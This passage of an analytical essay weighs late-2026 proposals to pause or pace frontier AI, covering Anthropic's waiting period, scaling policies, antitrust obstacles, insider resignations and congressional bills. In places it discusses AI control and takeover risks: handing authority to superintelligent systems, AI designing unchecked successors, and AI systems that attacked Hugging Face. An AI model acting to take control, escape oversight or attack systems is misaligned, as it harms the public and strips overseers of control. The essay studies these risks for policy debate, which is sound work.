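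Amodei's plan is also less like Alexander's than it appears. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting", and that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Giving up a lead to work on safety would sacrifice that advantage. If every company slows down equally, Anthropic keeps its place, so Amodei's support for an equal slowdown is little evidence of whether he would let a rival catch up.

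In November Amodei went further and proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before new models help with AI research, though Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference partly to pressure from investors. He calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

Making researchers wait 14 or 60 days before using each new model would gain much less than a year, because they would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because the wait applies again to each new model. Lifland gets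 similar results for earlier milestones, with a 14-day wait delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He still calls the commitment "non-negligible" and values the practice.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. In September he compared the industry to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

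Anthropic has made larger sacrifices than the waiting period. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that in recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security. More than 100 others are now following, including several of the people who led its capabilities work. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it can detect misuse better. A company that cared only about winning wouldn't reassign its best capabilities researchers. Investors didn't seem to mind much. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, but they were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement.

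The other companies have offered less that outsiders can measure. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards along with their limits on superintelligence. The day before, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest jump in Gemini's abilities to AI's work on improving itself.

### Promises to stop at a danger level

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Under the revised policy, it would delay development if it was ahead in the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

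Critics saw Anthropic's revised policy as a broken promise, and it was certainly a weaker commitment than the original. But it moved the company from something like SURA towards something like Alexander's Plan C, in which only a company with a lead is expected to stop. Under the revised policy, Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it has a lead and whether the risk is significant.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need. The revision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would publicly announce any such change. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further than anything the companies offer now by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building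 human-level AI first. That would be a very good way to pool a lead, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing.

Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically lead to a halt. Constantin notes that Anthropic recently said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now examines Anthropic's and found that they were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic announced the 14-day wait a few weeks later. Lifland doubts that thresholds can work well yet, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle arguments about whether a model is too dangerous. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

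Amodei makes one unconditional promise in his November essay. He believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and says "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On its face, this is a promise to do what SURA demands, for the same reason. But it doesn't cover the situation Plan C is designed for, in which a company thinks it could succeed with more time and has to decide whether to take that time.

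Amodei also writes that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though Dearnaley reads Anthropic's aim as exactly that. If Amodei means what he says, Anthropic, the company most likely to carry out Alexander's fallback, intends to use its position for influence all along rather than save up a lead and spend it at the end.

### Whether companies may legally pause together

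A joint pause would give the companies far more time than separate pauses, but agreeing to one might break the law. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges treat agreements to limit output especially severely. A promise by three companies not to train better models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low-priced engineering led to dangerous buildings. The court answered that competition law does not allow the argument that competition itself is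 harmful.

The government has also gone to court over an agreement to go slowly on a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduced smog, and they settled. An AI pause would be meant to protect the public, while the carmakers were delaying something that protected it. A judge might give weight to that difference, and courts generally allow more latitude for common safety standards than for limits on production. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that with billions of dollars in damages at stake.

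Congress could get around the problem by passing an exemption. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can already approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from competition claims. A company can also stop by itself, as in Irving's proposal, and hope that others independently do the same.

The first two routes depend on the government, but Alexander presents the fallback as what companies could do if politics fails. If they need a president's signature before they can pause together, politics can't have failed completely, and the plan starts to resemble the domestic regulation in AI 2040's plan C+. Without the signature, the companies probably have to pause separately, and each has only the few weeks in the first row of the table.

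### Whether insiders keep their principles

AI 2040 doesn't expect the winner of the race to slow down by itself. It says the industry has persuaded itself that it can work out how to control superintelligence along the way.

Their pessimism extends to people with good intentions. Someone joins a company to make AI safer and finds that safety work has more influence when the company is ahead, so they start to see helping it get ahead as safety work. Their colleagues agree, and their shares become more valuable. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon describes something similar for whole institutions: "no matter what the original goal, organizations converge to bringing it about faster".

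Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the Race to the Top. By competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages others to copy its safety practices, but also to race. He considers those practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade. He adds that Anthropic could have much of the same influence from second place. Amodei partly admits this, and also acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

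Alexander answers that insiders have often changed these companies, or given up a lot to quit. This argument has some merit, because people who had been thoroughly corrupted wouldn't have done what some insiders did. Anthropic exists because a group of OpenAI employees left over disagreements that included safety. After Kokotajlo refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI, the company released former employees from their agreements not to criticise it. Coxon gave up a senior job at Anthropic.

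Not all of this supports the fallback, though. People who quit on principle can no longer push for a pause from inside the company, and Plan C needs principled people who stay and win the argument. In the best-known attempt by insiders to overrule a frontier company's chief executive, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he hadn't been candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board never said it was trying to stop a dangerous model, so this didn't directly test whether insiders could force a pause. But it showed that employees with valuable shares and a popular leader can defeat a board that is supposed to be able to stop them.

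OpenAI's alignment staff were similarly disappointed. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led that team, resigned the following May, saying that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic.

Some of Anthropic's staff have responded to the charge of corruption. Amodei points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't. When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025, he put the chance that technology like its own would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. His decision to join anyway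 suggests that people at the company can see the objection clearly and still choose to work there.

#### Confidence as a reason not to stop

Sincere leaders might still refuse to pause if they trust themselves too much. Suppose a pause would halve the risk from a company's own system but add a 5% chance that a rival, whose system carries a 40% risk, finishes first. If the leaders put their own risk at 20%, pausing reduces the total to 11.5%, so they should pause. If they put it at 1%, pausing raises the total to about 2.5%, so they should carry on. With these invented figures, a pause is worthwhile only for leaders who think their own system has at least about a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe.

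Dearnaley says that Amodei has repeatedly put the overall chance of doom at around 15 to 25%. But Afterimage, another commenter on the delay, speculates that Amodei would put it below 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence first with him in charge. If that is right, Anthropic would decide not to stop because of the same confidence in its own carefulness that is supposed to make it fit to lead.

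Afterimage doesn't expect Amodei to fake a pause now, since he would lose a lot of trust for very little gain. The exception would be when superintelligence is only a few months away, which is also when Plan C calls for its pause. Good behaviour today is still evidence about character, but a six-week delay would hurt a company far less now than when it might determine who controls the technology.

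Outside evaluators reduce this problem somewhat. They can't force the company to stop training, but they can see whether it has stopped, which would make it harder for the company to lie.

### What happens after a successful pause

If Plan C works, the careful companies will release an aligned system far more intelligent than they are, just in time. Other people will still be building dangerous versions, so either humans or the aligned system will have to decide what to do next.

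Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) argues that no AI company has a real answer. Handoverism is a new word for planning to let AI systems take charge, on the assumption that they will do so for the right reasons. He thinks most company leaders know that people don't want this, but can offer only vague talk of democracy and the hope that wiser AI systems will help work something out. He considers every alternative he has seen worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

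The argument became public in late November, when Axios reported on opinions inside Anthropic. According to a summary by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, some employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI. Mowshowitz, who does not defend Anthropic's strategy, confirms that Amodei has always said this in public. The closest thing to an exception he could find was a slide from a 2023 presentation. He also thinks the report was unfair to treat any transfer of decisions as surrender, since people already let AI systems make small decisions whenever they ask one to write code.

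The policy writer Dean Ball had called handing over control the companies' "silent consensus". Leike also denied this, and Altman and Brockman wrote that AI development must preserve humanity's control over its own future.

These denials are probably sincere, but they describe what the companies don't want. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, comes closer to offering a plan. He would monitor AI systems to keep them under human control, and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that no misaligned system becomes strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its kind, but concludes that the plan amounts to improving today's methods step by step and hoping.

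Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of "handover". In Greenblatt's Plan C, the company hands over only its remaining alignment research to AI systems. People could in principle inspect the results and take the work back. Handing over government, the economy or an army is far harder to reverse. But a company in a hurry could slide from the first kind of handover into the second. If AI systems design their successors and people can't check the designs, people have already given up the most important decision, even if nobody announces it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants governments to require companies to report how much of this work they have automated.

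Keeping AI under human control is also dangerous. AI 2040 predicts that a tiny group, or even one person, would then command the world's only superintelligences for some months, and that some of their options would amount to taking over the world. The more reliably the AI systems obey the company, the more power its executives have. Although the companies' denials address the fear that AI will rule, they do little to reassure people who fear rule by the companies themselves.

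This objection also applies to AI 2040's good ending, where people depend on AI systems they can no longer switch off. But they get there over a decade, with many countries and companies involved and their research in public view. Under Alexander's fallback, Plan C, a few companies would make the same choices in a few weeks, with a careless competitor about to finish.

Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present course. His plan needs a cap on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told a *New York Times* reporter that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

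## Whether resignations and public warnings bring a pause closer

SURA's supporters hope that people who quit and warn the media and governments will persuade an outside force to step in. Whether this works is a separate question from whether anyone has a moral duty to quit.

Mowshowitz thinks resignations and public warnings clearly help, and he headed one part of his reply "People Quitting Major Labs While Raising Alarms Obviously Works". But Alexander believes SURA hurts even the chances of a global pause, because people who leave lose their influence, and open hostility to AI companies could turn researchers against the cause.

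The two men could both be right, because a resignation can get a lot of attention without changing what governments or companies do. To bring a pause closer, people have to notice the resignation, believe it and want a slowdown, and then a government or a group of companies has to act.

### Hinton and Kokotajlo

Leaving Google changed what Geoffrey Hinton was willing to say in public. In May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he had left the company, where he had worked part-time for a decade. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google. That March, more than a thousand people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Hinton hadn't signed because he didn't want to criticise Google or its competitors publicly while he still worked at Google.

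Four weeks after leaving Google, Hinton was among the first signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. His resignation may not have led to either, since ChatGPT had come out five months before he left and GPT-4 only weeks before. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the same statement without resigning. Hinton probably made the fear more respectable, because few scientists had done more to create the technology. But no frontier company paused, and Google released its first Gemini model in December. His case is also weak evidence of how much influence people lose by resigning, since a part-time researcher close to retirement had little to lose.

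Daniel Kokotajlo was almost unknown when he left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. His refusal to sign a non-disparagement clause helped free other former employees to speak. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. One of them, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Both men supported a California safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The next year, California's legislature passed a weaker law that protects employees who report catastrophic risks. This is the clearest connection between the 2024 departures and a law. The law makes later warnings easier but does not slow AI development.

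Kokotajlo's larger influence came from *AI 2027*, which he told Lawfare "went mega viral". He could hardly have published it while working at OpenAI, since it describes a company much like OpenAI losing control of its AI systems. Its success made him a natural witness for Congress. On 30 September 2026, two months after *AI 2040* appeared, he told a Senate subcommittee that he saw a 50% chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028.

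Kokotajlo's resignation is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's view. If he had stayed, he would have been one governance researcher among many, and Congress would probably never have heard of him. But he spent more than two years building a forecasting group and writing detailed scenarios, which few people who resign will do. And although Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, President Trump said in the autumn of 2026 that the United States wouldn't slow AI development.

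Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 fits Alexander's theory better, since OpenAI disbanded his superintelligence team within days. But the team had been struggling to get computing power, so it may already have had little influence. Leike's move to Anthropic also fit Alexander's fallback better than SURA.

### Coxon and the replies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. In one post, he suggested that the remedy might include a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post within five days. Leike's resignation post had reached 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a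 safeguards research team at Anthropic, drew about a million when he resigned in February 2026.

The warnings were similar, so something else must explain most of the difference. According to paddo, it was the response from people still inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic has no plan yet. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account broadly accurate, and OpenAI's chief scientist said the moment called for extreme caution. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) likewise says these public endorsements were what set the case apart from earlier resignations.

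Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had kept private once they see that others share it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that such cascades can be hard to predict. Suppose each of ten employees will speak up only after a certain number of others have. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. When the first speaks, all ten end up speaking. But if the second employee needs two others instead of one, the first speaks alone, even though nobody else's requirement has changed.

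So Sharma's resignation could fail and Coxon's succeed without either being more persuasive, and the next person to quit can't count on getting the audience Coxon had.

Events such as the Hugging Face breach, which Yglesias mentions, had prepared that audience. The technology journalist Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, adds that the companies had become far richer and more widely distrusted since 2023, and that people had started to resent their data centres. Merchant doesn't believe AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the fear that it will may still help a movement against the industry.

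Coxon's effect beyond drawing attention is harder to establish. Two more AI employees quit that week. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised to soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Sanders was already drafting that bill, according to paddo, and he had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in February. Coxon probably gave him a good time to talk about it. The reaction of Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who called the posts "scary as hell", may matter more, since a bill needs votes from both parties.

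Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or tone, but does not seem to have prompted it. Anthropic had called in June for a way to slow down together, and Amodei attributed his change of mind to the summer's events. The heads of rival companies also backed him almost at once, which suggests some preparation. Amodei ruled out halting training, the remedy Coxon had suggested.

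Coxon's case isn't much of a test of Alexander's worry either. He seems to have joined Anthropic only in July, though Yglesias described him as a senior employee, and he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, rather than on alignment. By Alexander's own reasoning, Coxon's departure did little harm to the company's safety work. The people who turned the resignation into national news were mostly safety staff who had stayed.

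### The employees' letter

Six weeks before Coxon quit, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and the total passed 1,200 within a day. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors. According to Nolan, the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

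The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the ones he had talked to "don't want a pause", though they want to be able to have one later. So many people could sign partly because the request was modest. When a chief executive has signed, an employee risks very little by signing too. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked $2 million when he left, so outsiders had more reason to believe he meant what he said.

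But a large number of current employees can show, as one former employee can't, that the fear is common among people who still have strong reasons to keep quiet. Kokotajlo found the letter very encouraging. He told Lawfare that the companies had basically planned to race until then, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had now more or less endorsed the idea that governments should be able to slow them down.

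In September and November, the company leaders made more specific proposals for pacing. The letter probably helped them by making the subject safe to discuss, and may have done the same for the employees who later agreed with Coxon. In Granovetter's terms, each of them already knew that a thousand colleagues had spoken. But the Hugging Face breach came before both the letter and the resignation, and may have caused much of what people attribute to either. The government hadn't built the tools by December.

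A LessWrong discussion, *safety researchers should take public stance*, covers a bolder option, in which safety staff stay in their jobs and say publicly that AI development should stop. One participant supports a global ban or pause and calls the present way of developing AI "completely insane". Another doubts that a ban is the best plan, and doubts that the main obstacle to one is that people don't know how many safety researchers want it. After September 2026, people knew much more about what those researchers believed, but three months later there was still no ban. This supports the second participant slightly, though three months is a short time in politics.

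### What Congress has proposed

In December 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main limit as a route to a pause |
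|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models | sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | government approval before a company releases an advanced model | approval for release comes after training |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | most measures would start after 18 months |

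The limit on release matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. One of the systems that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A company could also use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is what the employees' letter was about.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a slowdown, since officials could use it to limit the pace of AI progress. But if Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures wouldn't start until September 2028, three months before the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse.

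None of these proposals would stop a Chinese developer. But Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a deal with China would be more likely if the United States had already put a good version of it into practice at home, and he somewhat regrets that *AI 2040* doesn't show this happening. If he is right, even a weak regulator could be a useful start, provided it learned how to inspect AI companies.

The Trump administration has already held models back without a new law. In the summer of 2026 it had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another. Officials acted under export controls, and they were responding to what the models could do, not to a resignation. This suggests that alarming capabilities can get a government to act faster than an employee's resignation can.

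### Whether to involve the public

Americans supported the idea of a pause before anyone in these cases had quit. In April 2023, a month before Hinton's announcement, YouGov found that 69% of US adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research group, worded its question differently and found 51% in favour and 25% against. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a poll in which 64% said superhuman AI should either never be built or not be built until it was proven safe.

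Public opinion of AI had not improved by the spring of 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But people can dislike AI without caring about extinction. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. When campaigners marched on Anthropic's office in March 2026 to demand a conditional pause, at most a couple of hundred people came.

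People who resign have to make the public care enough about slowing AI down to vote or protest about it, and connect the public's worries about jobs and data centres with the danger of superintelligence. They don't have to convince the public that AI should slow down.

Some of Grace's acquaintances would rather not involve the public, because they fear it might do almost anything once roused. Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous. This fits her relaxed view of clumsy regulation, since even an angry public that got the details wrong would usually push for rules that slow AI down.

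The commentator Anton Leicht has a more specific worry, which Transformer describes. A popular movement needs causes that attract many people, such as child safety or a halt to new data centres, and it might stop campaigning about the risk of extinction. It could also waste the credibility that experts now have with politicians. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will pass something on AI in any case, and that whoever takes part will shape it. McCoy has the better argument, because AI is now in the news every week and the debate can no longer be confined to experts. Leicht's warning is still useful to anyone choosing what such a movement should ask for.

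The risk of violence is harder to dismiss. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on the server of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence one might expect against oil executives, and argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who believes an AI company will kill everyone within three years may feel more desperate than one who worries about sea levels in 2100. Campaigners can reasonably accept this risk and still take care over how they talk about the people who build AI.

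### Reading so few cases

Hinton, Kokotajlo, Leike, Sharma and Coxon all left their jobs in eventful years for AI. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a resignation from that of a new model or a security breach. They are also unrepresentative, since people remember the departures that made news.

The successes of people who stay are even harder to count. If an alignment researcher persuades an executive to delay a model by a month, outsiders may never hear about it, whereas a resignation is meant to be public. The available evidence therefore favours Mowshowitz's side more than it should, and Alexander could be right about influence inside companies even if he can't point to many examples.

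Even so, the record suggests that public resignations don't generally hurt the cause of a pause. After the most prominent one, company leaders and senators from both parties moved closer to the position of the person who had quit, at least in what they said. Alexander's fear that AI researchers would react with hostility looks less justified after so many of them agreed with Coxon. But nobody has tried what SURA calls for, which is for all the worried alignment staff at a careful company to leave together, and we can't tell what that would do from the departure of one pretraining researcher.

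The evidence is also too coarse to settle whether an individual employee should resign. By AI 2040's estimates, an increase of less than one percentage point in the chance of a verified slowdown could justify the departure of a small share of careful employees, and no one could detect a change that small in a handful of cases. Employees therefore have to judge by what would be lost if they left and who would listen, so a public resignation is easier to defend for someone who trains more capable models than for someone who looks for flaws in them.
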